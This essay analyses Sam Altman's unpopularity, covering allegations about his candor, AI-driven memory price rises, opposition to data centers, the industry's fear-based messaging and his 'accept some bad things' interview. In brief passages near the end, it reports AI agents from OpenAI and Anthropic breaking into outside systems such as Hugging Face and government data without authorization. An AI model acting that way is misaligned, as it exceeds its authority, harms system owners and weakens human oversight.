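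Altman's fullest reply came four days after the New Yorker article. At 3:45 that morning, someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house. It bounced off and hurt no one. Altman posted a family photograph, hoping to discourage the next attacker, called the article "incendiary", and said he had underestimated the power of words. TheWrap reported that he admitted he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and had handled himself badly in the dispute with the old board. He apologized to people he had hurt, but said he was proud of having refused to give Musk sole control of OpenAI.

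Altman's apology was more personal than most chief executives would offer, and he wrote it on a day when anger would have been understandable. It was also general. He admitted to avoiding conflict and making mistakes, but not to deceiving anyone.

The article did not turn everyone against Altman. After working on it for a year and a half, Farrow said he "emerged from this reporting not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain". He said he felt oddly connected to Altman, and thought Altman was facing the consequences of his people-pleasing more sincerely than before. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complained that the article was not coherent. The blogger had abandoned the draft but published it after the attack on Altman's house, adding that the rhetoric about AI had become too extreme. Neither writer was quite an admirer, but both ended up more sympathetic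 to Altman than a list of the allegations would suggest.

### What the public could know

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked with Altman, negotiated with him or sued him. Most Americans have never dealt with him, and few will have read the 16,000-word New Yorker article about people who sat in a meeting where he denied what he had just said. Insiders' reasons for distrusting him can explain his public image only if some version of those reasons reached the public.

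The public heard some version of the complaints from people who have worked with Altman. His firing was front-page news, and the board's phrase about his candor was short enough to remember. Texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive, released at the Musk trial, became memes and parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi told everyone on stage to hold hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, would not. The clip went viral, although Amodei blamed the awkwardness on bad organization. Someone who saw only these fragments might well conclude that people who know Altman don't like him.

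Crooked Media's episode about Altman came out in March 2026, before the New Yorker article and the trial, so those events can only have spread or reinforced an image that already existed. His firing came early enough to have created that image. But people who followed the firing at the time also saw nearly the whole staff demand his return, and many probably concluded that the board had mishandled it.

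People could also distrust Altman without hearing from insiders, just by comparing his positions over time. He once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, but later announced a huge data-center project with him on the first full day of Trump's second term. He urged the Biden administration to regulate AI more heavily, then welcomed the Trump administration, which wanted to regulate it less. In early 2026, the government banned its agencies from using Anthropic's AI after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz said Altman publicly backed Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract.

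Each of these reversals can be defended. Companies have to work with whoever is president, and a company can share a rival's principles while bidding for its business. Altman told Farrow that he had adapted to changing circumstances, and Farrow thought this was not totally unfair. But voters call politicians flip-floppers for smaller reversals. Because Altman's reversals happened in public, they are more likely to have influenced ordinary Americans than any other evidence about his character. They are also weaker evidence of dishonesty than what his colleagues describe.

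Altman's critics therefore have a good argument that he deserves distrust, but a weaker one that his conduct is why the public distrusts him. Even if he is unreliable in private, the public could distrust him for an unrelated reason, such as fear of losing work to ChatGPT. His former colleagues' many accusations may still add to that distrust if his position makes people readier to believe them.

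### Aronoff's objection

Kate Aronoff argued in The New Republic that technology executives benefit when the public talks about their opinions and moral character instead of about regulating their companies (*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, 2026). She was writing on October 6, during what she called a "media blitz" by Altman. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) had made a related argument in April, in response to the New Yorker article, that the AI industry would demand the same scale and speed, at the public's expense, whoever led it.

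Aronoff's objection is about what people should pay attention to. It doesn't count against the explanation, because something true can still be a distraction. Jacobin's argument challenges the explanation more directly. If any chief executive would have built the same data centers and taken the same Pentagon contract, Americans who are angry about those things are wrong to blame Altman's character. They could still blame him for misleading people, including by exaggerating about ping-pong, because competition with Google may have forced OpenAI to build faster but didn't force him to do that.

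Character also matters to regulation, because the main alternative to binding rules is trusting the people who run companies to keep their promises of good behavior. Mother Jones quoted the New Yorker's finding that Altman publicly welcomed regulation but "quietly lobbied against it", and mentioned reports that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to scale back its AI rules. Legislators who know this have good reason to write a law instead of accepting a pledge.

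But Aronoff has a strong case on the remedy. The 2023 directors fired Altman over concerns about his character, and after five days of chaos he was chief executive again. Even if they had succeeded, OpenAI would have had a new leader but no new laws to obey. Rules requiring outsiders to test its models would guard against an executive's honest mistakes as well as lies.

Altman's own explanation seems to hold up slightly better against her objection because it is not about his character. But it covers only other people's feelings. A company can wait for skepticism to fade, or try to win people over on another podcast. A demand for regulation would be harder for Altman to deal with, because he would have to say which rules he would accept.

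## Memory prices, data centers and who pays for AI

People who have read nothing about Altman's character can still be angry about the price of a phone or an electricity bill. That anger could explain his unpopularity whether or not he is honest, but only if the costs are real and people blame him for them.

### Why memory became expensive

Every phone, personal computer and server has working memory, which holds whatever the device is using at the moment. The usual kind is DRAM, often just called RAM. Three companies make more than 90% of it: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A new factory costs over $10 billion and takes years to build, so they can't quickly produce much more. They also have reason to be cautious, because memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and all three lost billions and cut production.

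Then AI companies began buying memory. A chip that runs a large AI model can spend much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory next to it. This is a stack of thin DRAM chips, wired together vertically, that delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. The few companies that make ordinary DRAM also make high-bandwidth memory, on the same production lines and from the same silicon wafers. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. So when a manufacturer switches a line over, each gigabyte it makes for AI means about three fewer for phones and laptops. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM.

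Buyers who feared running out of memory signed long supply agreements. On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data-center program, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month, or about 40% of the world's DRAM output. White (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible”*, wrote that OpenAI is allowed to buy that much, which makes the deals sound firmer than they were. They were letters of intent, and OpenAI may never have ordered close to that amount. But phone makers reading the news could not know that, so they had good reason to secure their own supply early. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to serve bigger customers, mainly data centers.

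A 32-gigabyte memory kit for a desktop computer cost around $100 in the summer of 2025 and more than $300 by the end of the year. Even a modest shortage can raise prices this much because buyers have no substitute for memory. A company that has spent tens of thousands of dollars on an AI chip will pay almost anything for the memory it needs to use the chip, and a phone maker can't leave memory out either. Prices keep rising until some buyers give up, usually those with the least money.

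The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026). In the same forecast, reported on December 3, IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than the year before. It expected phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% each in 2026 and to fall further in 2027.

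The 29% is an increase in the average price of a phone, not in the price of every phone. The average rises when cheap phones disappear from the shops, even if the price of the others stays the same. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects that number to fall to about 180 million in 2027.

When memory prices rise, cheap phones go up by a larger percentage because memory is a larger share of what they cost to make. Suppose a $150 phone has $20 worth of memory, a $1,000 phone has $60 worth, and the price of memory triples. If the makers pass on the whole increase, the cheap phone goes up by $40, or 27%, and the expensive one by $120, or 12%. People shopping for a $150 phone are also less likely to have the extra money.

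### The remark about home computers

Altman made his remark about memory during this shortage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* places it 29 minutes into his conversation with Collison, in a section that Cheeky Pint labeled "Compute". Altman and Collison were discussing local inference, which means running an AI model on one's own machine instead of in a data center.

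Altman said that many people want this and assume that free models on home computers will make data centers unnecessary. He thought they had it backwards. He said it was "quite terrible" for global allocation if everybody kept some of the world's scarce DRAM in their own computers and used it only 5% of the time. When supply is so tight, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud". White reported that Altman then talked about Jalapeno, a chip OpenAI is designing with AI's help, and said people have "a shared interest" in how the world uses its limited chipmaking capacity.

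The technology press reported the remark the next day, mostly without sympathy. Elon Musk joined the criticism over the weekend, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk criticises Sam Altman for saying it's 'quite terrible'* (2026) covered it on November 2. Moore (2026) took the headline *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* from Musk's reply and wrote that, for once, Musk was right. Musk's defense of home computer users is odd, since his own AI company has filled enormous buildings in Memphis with the same memory.

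On November 4, Altman replied on X that people had taken him out of context. "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory", he wrote, adding that he wanted people to put as much of it as they liked in their computers and that the solution was to make more. *Sam Altman becomes 'Ram Altman' on X after backlash over RAM comments* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that he also changed his display name to "Ram Altman" at a user's suggestion. The Indian press was covering his interview with Shamani the same day, and in India Ram is also the name of a god. An engineer built a tool that emails Altman about the unused RAM in a user's PC.

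His complaint about context is partly fair. Some headlines said he objected to RAM in PCs in general, when he was arguing with people who think home computers can replace data centers. But he did say "everybody" and "their own computer", and even a listener who wasn't hostile could hear a rich man saying that other people own too much. He also never took back the argument. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼回应内存言论争议* (2026), pointed out that his clarification shifted the emphasis to production but didn't retract the claim that data centers have higher utilization.

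Making more memory would help, and with enough for everyone there would be nothing to argue about, but it takes time. A factory approved today won't help anyone buying a laptop this Christmas. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* found the solution unconvincing. OpenAI's own orders are also part of the reason for the shortage.

### Working through the efficiency argument

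Altman's argument is stronger than the reaction to it suggested. The following numbers are made up, apart from his 5%.

If 100 people each run an AI model at home, and each model needs 24 gigabytes of memory to run (20 for the model and 4 for the user's conversation), together they set aside 2,400 gigabytes. If each person uses the model 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, only 120 of those gigabytes are in use on average.

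Suppose they share a server instead. On average five of them are using it at any moment, but people keep similar hours, so it should be able to handle 20 at once. All 20 can share one copy of the model, which takes 20 gigabytes, and their conversations take another 80. The server therefore needs 100 gigabytes to do what took 2,400 at home. If it uses high-bandwidth memory, those 100 gigabytes use as much wafer area as 300 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is still an eighth of what the home users set aside.

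Altman is clearly right so far, but the comparison assumes that without the local model, those 2,400 gigabytes would be available to someone else. Sozinov objected in *Quite terrible* that people have other uses for memory, such as games and everyday programs. If each of the 100 people would buy a 32-gigabyte computer instead of a 16-gigabyte one only to run the AI, sharing a server saves 16 gigabytes per person. That is 1,600 gigabytes in total, or 1,300 after subtracting the server's share. If they would have bought 32 gigabytes anyway, to play games or edit video, sharing saves nothing, because their local models use memory that would otherwise sit idle, while the server takes more memory from the supply.

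Why people buy memory therefore matters a great deal. Altman's figure of 5% is plausible for somebody who asks an AI model a few questions in the evening. It is much less plausible for computers in general, and GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time* disputed it on behalf of gamers.

A second weakness is that sharing memory in data centers gets more AI out of each gigabyte but doesn't necessarily leave more memory for ordinary buyers. AI companies keep buying memory after their data centers have replaced people's home models. OpenAI uses its memory to run much larger models for many more people, and to train the next ones. If everybody gave up local AI tomorrow, AI companies would probably buy the freed memory, and a laptop would cost about the same.

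### Reasons to keep memory at home

In *Sam Altman Thinks Your RAM Belongs in AI Data Centers*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) defended individual ownership on free-market principles. That defense is a good answer to anyone who wants to tell people what to keep in their computers, but a poor one to high prices, because the free market has been sending memory to data centers, which pay more for it. A believer in markets can resent Altman's opinion of home computers but has little ground to complain about memory prices.

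Privacy gives people a more practical reason to want memory in their own computers. If they run a model there, they can ask it questions without sending them to a company that may have to keep them, as ChatGPT users do. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected to the order, which lasted for months, so this wasn't a case of bad faith, but the order wouldn't have affected chats with a local model.

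Delay is a weaker reason. Sending a question to a data center and back usually adds a fraction of a second, which hardly matters when the answer takes several seconds to write. The delay matters more for a game, or for a program that completes words as someone types.

Local models also work offline. Earlier in the same Cheeky Pint conversation, Altman described a "crazy moment" when Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, went down at OpenAI. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way", said Altman, but the outage had made him wonder what would happen if they couldn't. A model on a laptop would have kept running, though it would have been worse than Codex.

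Altman has since accepted some of this. At a conference held by the news site Semafor on November 16, he called home tinkering "great" and said people had misinterpreted his October remark, though there was "a true part" to it, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a lot"*. In a shortage, he said, the optimal thing would be to ask "can we share this memory and have it working 100% of the time". But he acknowledged other tradeoffs, including people's wish to run AI at home, and said optimal use might not be the right basis for the decision.

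### Data centers as neighbors

AI can affect people through the memory prices they pay in shops and the data centers built near their homes. According to Tangermann, protesters have been fighting $130 billion worth of data-center investment, arguing that the buildings benefit a few wealthy people while threatening water supplies, raising the cost of living and polluting the air.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. Use has grown since then, and power plants consume a good deal more water generating the data centers' electricity. Still, water is mainly a local problem. A large data center can use as much water as a small town, which matters a lot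 in a desert.

Data centers also pollute the air nearby. They keep diesel generators for emergencies, and some burn gas on site because the grid can't supply power quickly enough. The best-known case involves Musk's company xAI rather than Altman's. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. People living nearby, in neighborhoods that already had bad air, were understandably unhappy.

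OpenAI has also faced local opposition to a data center. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a small farming community in Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a huge data center. The developer sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that the site would be part of Stargate. Residents had a say through their elected board and still lost, which is likely to make people feel that AI is being imposed on them.

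On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted directly on 41 local data center measures, by CNBC's count, most of them to restrict construction. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

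Local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so voters in these 41 places may be angrier than people in the rest of the country. The votes were also about data centers, not Altman, and many of the projects had nothing to do with OpenAI. But an industry with reasonable public goodwill would have won more than one of these votes.

### Whether data centers raise household bills

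The complaint about electricity bills affects the most people, and the evidence on it is mixed. A new data center can raise or lower bills.

Data centers can push up electricity prices by competing for power that is already scarce. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost through their bills. In the auction for the year starting June 2025, the price was more than nine times the previous one, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of this to data centers, including ones that PJM expected but that hadn't been built yet. The retirement of old power plants and changes to the auction rules also raised the price. In New Jersey, household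 bills rose by roughly 17% to 20% that June, mostly because of the auction.

A data center can also push bills down. Much of an electricity bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment that costs the same however much electricity flows through it. If a big new customer uses the existing equipment and pays its share, everybody else's share shrinks. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in the states where electricity demand grew fastest. They warned that this might not last, and their data stop before the big PJM increase took effect.

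Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. In 2024, its legislature's auditors found that data centers were paying for the electric service they received. But the auditors estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because utilities would have to build many new power plants and lines.

Someone in New Jersey who blames AI for part of a higher electricity bill is probably right. In a state with spare power plants, the same complaint may well be wrong, since bills there have risen mainly for other reasons, such as the cost of replacing old lines and repairing storm damage. Most people can't tell which situation they are in, so when their bill rises as a data center is being built, they naturally blame the data center.

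### What the industry answers

The companies mainly respond that they will cover their own costs. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, and to put back more water than it uses. OpenAI made a similar promise about electricity for its Stargate sites that month. The companies also point to tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's densest cluster of data centers and collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them, which lets it keep taxes on homes lower.

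A promise not to affect prices is much harder to check than a promise to pay for a particular power line, because in a regional market like PJM's, one company's demand raises the price for everyone, including people several states away who will get none of the tax revenue.

Rules would be more reassuring than promises, and some already exist. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered new large data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they'll need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Without this rule, other customers could have to pay for lines to a data center that never opened. After it took effect, developers' requests for power there fell by more than half, which suggests many of the plans were never very serious.

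Two weeks after the ballot measures, Altman said at the Semafor conference that "I personally have a lot of sympathy" for people who don't want a data center in their community. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026), an AFP story carried by Deccan Chronicle, quoted him as saying that the way the industry builds data centers and deals with communities "is not working for people". He still expected data centers to get built, saying that "the ecosystem will adapt" and that "we have a giant country. We have a lot of space."

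This was franker than his remark to TIME in August that people hate data centers "right now, at least", which made the hatred sound temporary. In November he accepted that the industry was doing something wrong. But building on empty land solves only some of the problem. A remote data center won't keep anyone awake or drain a town's wells, but it can still raise electricity bills across the region if it connects to the same grid, and it needs just as much memory wherever it is built.

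### From the costs to Altman

Even if AI were entirely to blame for all these costs, a person whose new phone is too expensive would still have to connect the price with memory, memory with AI, and AI with Altman before blaming him. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are also buying memory and building data centers.

People who build their own computers made those connections long ago, because they follow memory prices closely. Altman's remark gave them a person to be angry at and a sentence to quote. But they are a small part of the public, and other people may know only that phones have become expensive. Altman also made the remark too late for it to have caused his reputation.

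Data centers are easier to connect with Altman because OpenAI's name is on some of the biggest projects, including Stargate, the $500 billion program he announced with Trump. If data centers are why people dislike him, the dislike should be strongest in places where one is planned nearby or electricity bills have risen sharply.

Memory prices do little to explain why Americans in particular would dislike Altman, which was Shamani's question. DRAM sells on a world market, and the phones disappearing fastest are the cheap ones, which matter far more in India than in the United States. Many of Shamani's listeners therefore have more reason than most Americans to resent AI's effect on phone prices.

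## Whether the industry frightened the public itself

Higher prices and new data centers may have turned people against AI. In August 2026, Altman suggested that the people building it had made things worse by spending years telling everyone how dangerous it was.

### What he told Senra

In the David Senra interview released on August 23, Altman said AI builders had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the technology's benefits or how to limit its harms. Free Press Journal reported that they had talked for years about extinction and job losses. Altman wanted them to offer people "more power and personal freedom" instead.

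Altman thought the industry presented even its optimism badly. The usual pitch is that AI will cure diseases and make goods cheap, and that people will lose some control over their lives in return. He parodied it as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". This is a sharper criticism than saying that companies forgot to mention the benefits, because it implies that even generous benefits would leave the public in a subordinate position.

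Altman named nobody, but many listeners took him to mean Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate large numbers of jobs. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had already told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "our positive message will win over time", according to Platformer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. So Altman's explanation in August could be true, but it was also a sales pitch that his company had been using for months.

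Altman did not attribute all of the public's skepticism to the industry's messaging. He told Senra that some of it was "probably good", according to the Washington Examiner. In a TIME interview the same month, he said that "people are pretty negative on AI" and that OpenAI had "clearly had some missteps as a company", as ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported. According to the headline of Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he lamented making the technology seem "scary". If the headline is fair, he has accepted some of the blame himself, whereas the phrase "as a field" left unclear who was responsible.

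AI company leaders wrote about the benefits of AI at length, so it is hard to argue that they neglected them. In September 2024 Altman published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which he promised AI tutors for every child and prosperity beyond what people can now imagine. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very long essay in which he argued that AI could pack a century of medical progress into a decade or less. The bigger problem was that they tended to mix promises with threats. In August 2025 Altman said that if he were graduating from college he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", and acknowledged that "some classes of jobs will totally go away". Lichtenberg (2025) reported both remarks in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*, and students about to graduate probably remembered the one about jobs better.

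### His own warnings

Altman had been frightening people about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. In a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that if humans stopped being the fittest species, "we may go away". That year he also said, at least partly as a joke, that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

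Fortune (2023) opened a June 2023 collection of Altman's worries with the joke. The collection also included an interview with the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, in which he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". He also said in the interview that accidental misuse worried him more in the short term, but few people repeated that qualification.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong it can go quite wrong". NewsBusters' *OpenAI CEO*, a post on a conservative media-monitoring site, complained that he then presented his own company as the answer. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

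He was less consistent about jobs. Fortune (2023) reported in December that he had once been very afraid AI would do every job, from checkout clerk to doctor. By then he expected it to be a tool that changed how people work, as mobile phones had, though he thought the darker possibility "worth being very honest about". In 2026 he said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, but in other appearances he still forecast that whole categories of work would disappear.

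Altman complained about the industry's message but also added to it. On September 2, ten days after the Senra interview came out, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later, he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that neither claim was false and that OpenAI "needs both of them believed". A company raising enormous sums has to persuade investors that its models are powerful, which a sober warning does quite well, but it also has to give customers a reason to be glad about them.

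### The attack on his house

A 20-year-old man was accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house early on April 10, 2026. According to a criminal complaint cited by Platformer, he then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center project, and left a note reading "no data centers". OpenAI said a later shooting near Altman's property was unrelated.

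In the blog post he wrote that Friday, Altman said the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society was going through perhaps the largest change ever. He said the democratic process had to remain more powerful than companies. He ended by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to try to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called the violence morally wrong but said Altman and his fellow chief executives had raised tensions in the first place. Besides Altman's warnings, he quoted Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up". The public's disdain for AI "was not invented by journalists", Newton wrote. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so his criticism of OpenAI calls for some caution, though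 here he also held Anthropic's founder partly responsible.

Newton argued that the companies taught the public to fear AI, but added that this in no way meant Altman deserved to be attacked. People can easily move from his argument to the uglier claim that the labs "brought this on themselves", which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, asked people to stop making even if they believe it is accurate. Newton also thought that the people behind the recent attacks seemed too disturbed to see that bullets would not stop AI. One disturbed man's crime is poor evidence of how a decade of warnings affected everyone else.

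Newton's better complaint was about what OpenAI did between warnings. It lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. During the debate over a later California bill, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported the bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was steering OpenAI's critics. In 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. People can forgive a company for warning of a danger or for lobbying, but it is much harder to forgive one that says its product might kill everyone and then fights the rules meant to prevent that.

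### The industry's political spending

The industry also tried to win the argument with money. Its best-known group was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its largest donors. One of the group's early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

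In October Altman admitted that the spending had failed, according to *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). A few days earlier Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by the end of the month AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

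Altman might count this as another case of bad communication. Campaign ads are a poor way to explain a technology, so their failure does not show that a better explanation would fail. But the spending probably also did harm, because people who already worry that a few AI companies have too much power are unlikely to be reassured when they learn that the companies' executives are paying to influence congressional elections.

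### "Some bad things"

On October 4 Politico published an interview with Altman to launch Decoded, its new technology newsletter and podcast. The reporter Brendan Bordelon asked Altman how his worldview differed from Amodei's. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had backed him the same day.

Altman said, "I think there's a lot of daylight". Thubron (2026) quotes his next sentence most fully, in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"*. Altman contrasted OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people" and said the company believed that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and "people having the agency". He added that the lighter regulation OpenAI favored meant accepting that some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience".

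Altman said he would refuse a trade that offered a world with no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Such a world might require severe restrictions on access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quotes him as saying that this could also "go horribly wrong", by shutting people out of the power and control over the future that they ought to have. Altman said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

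He also said people should "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed less than Altman suggested. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models, known as frontier models. Amodei has called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to test AI models and block unsafe ones. The FAA lets airliners fly knowing that one will eventually crash, so a regulator modeled on it would also accept some bad outcomes. In August, OpenAI had backed California's AI safety law and asked for it to be extended to cover the monitoring of models during development. Both companies would tolerate ordinary harms but not catastrophes. They differ mainly over how far AI companies should decide for themselves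 where to draw that line.

### How the headlines shortened it

Most headlines mentioned the bad things but left out Altman's limit on them. Stanciuc's put "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, although the words in the article were "some bad things". Futurism's headline for Tangermann (2026), *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, ended with "for the Glories of AI". The Daily Beast's headline for Forster (2026), *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, left out what he had proclaimed. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) quoted him correctly. Fox Business's headline for Revell (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, was among the mildest.

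Altman has some reason to feel unfairly treated, since someone who saw only the headlines could easily think he had asked the world to put up with anything. Fortune called the answer a "tone shift" because he had recently told the magazine that a one-in-ten chance of AI killing people this decade was too much to accept, Sunil reported. But the two statements are consistent, since a risk of that size clearly counts as catastrophic under his distinction.

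The full answer has its own problem, because the first item on his list of tolerable harms was "major hacks". He seems to have meant hacks by people misusing AI, but that summer OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and others had accessed Australian government data. Anyone who had followed the news could reasonably think he was asking for forgiveness in advance. It is also unclear whether he would count those break-ins as tolerable. They did limited damage, which makes them sound bounded, but the agents were doing things nobody had authorized, which is how a loss of control would begin.

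### What the critics objected to

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said "no dice" to the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs get to make that decision" for everyone else. He was not a neutral critic, since Florida had asked a judge the week before to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. But his complaint would apply to anyone who ran OpenAI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime AI skeptic, objected to who would profit, paraphrasing Altman as saying "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

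Other critics did attack the trade itself. Thubron listed harms he thought AI had already caused, including mass job losses, pollution and noise from data centers, copyright infringement and the memory shortage, and said the concrete benefits were harder to list. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), published by an environmental nonprofit, argued that the industry oversells the benefits by citing what AI will supposedly do rather than what it can do now. That argument was weak by October 2026, when over a billion people were using ChatGPT every week, presumably because they found it useful. Thubron's list is harder to dismiss, though he mixed large harms with small ones and did not show that AI caused them all.

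Even these critics disputed the terms of the trade more than the idea of making one. Almost everyone accepts some harm in exchange for some benefit. If a public agency with no money at stake had said that the world should accept some bad things from AI, most people would probably have considered it common sense. Most of the anger therefore seems to have been about someone in Altman's position proposing the trade, and DeSantis and Marcus said nothing about his honesty.

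Another objection to the trade applies no matter who proposes it. Altman compared total good with total bad, but the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Suppose a chatbot saves a million people an hour each and also helps a scammer empty a widow's savings account. The total good may well outweigh the harm, but nobody has asked the widow, and she may never have used the chatbot. Altman's appeal to agency does not help her, because the agency belongs to the users. It would help if the company or its insurers had to compensate people for some of the harm. The Illinois bill is therefore awkward for Altman, because OpenAI was asking the public to accept bad things while backing a law that would limit what it had to pay for them.

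### Whether the warnings were right

Under Altman's explanation, the companies are to blame for scaring the public needlessly if they exaggerated their warnings. If the warnings were honest, the companies told people an unpleasant truth and people reacted sensibly.

The warnings about losing control of AI look honest. Altman was giving them in 2015, when he had no AI company to promote, and he was still giving them in 2026, when OpenAI was heading for a public share offering. "We have not solved alignment", he told Fortune, meaning that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. He said he got nervous when he heard rumors that some people thought they could safely continue training because their model was "a nice guy". Events had also begun to support the warnings. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into outside systems without permission,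 and OpenAI paused development of its most advanced models after one showed too many signs of dangerous behavior. These events are evidence people can check that the companies cannot always control what they build, though a model breaking into a website is far less serious than human extinction.

The case that the warnings were exaggerated is stronger for warnings about jobs. Altman himself was glad to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. A false alarm about work does harm because people choose what to study years in advance and may give up on a career that would have lasted. If the fear leads to very strict laws, people may also have to wait longer for new medicines. Frightening predictions can also serve the people who make them. Telling a senator that AI could go quite wrong implies that AI is tremendously powerful, and a founder who adds that this is why he started his company has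 turned the danger into an advertisement. This doesn't mean anyone lied, since a person can believe a warning and also notice that it is good for business.

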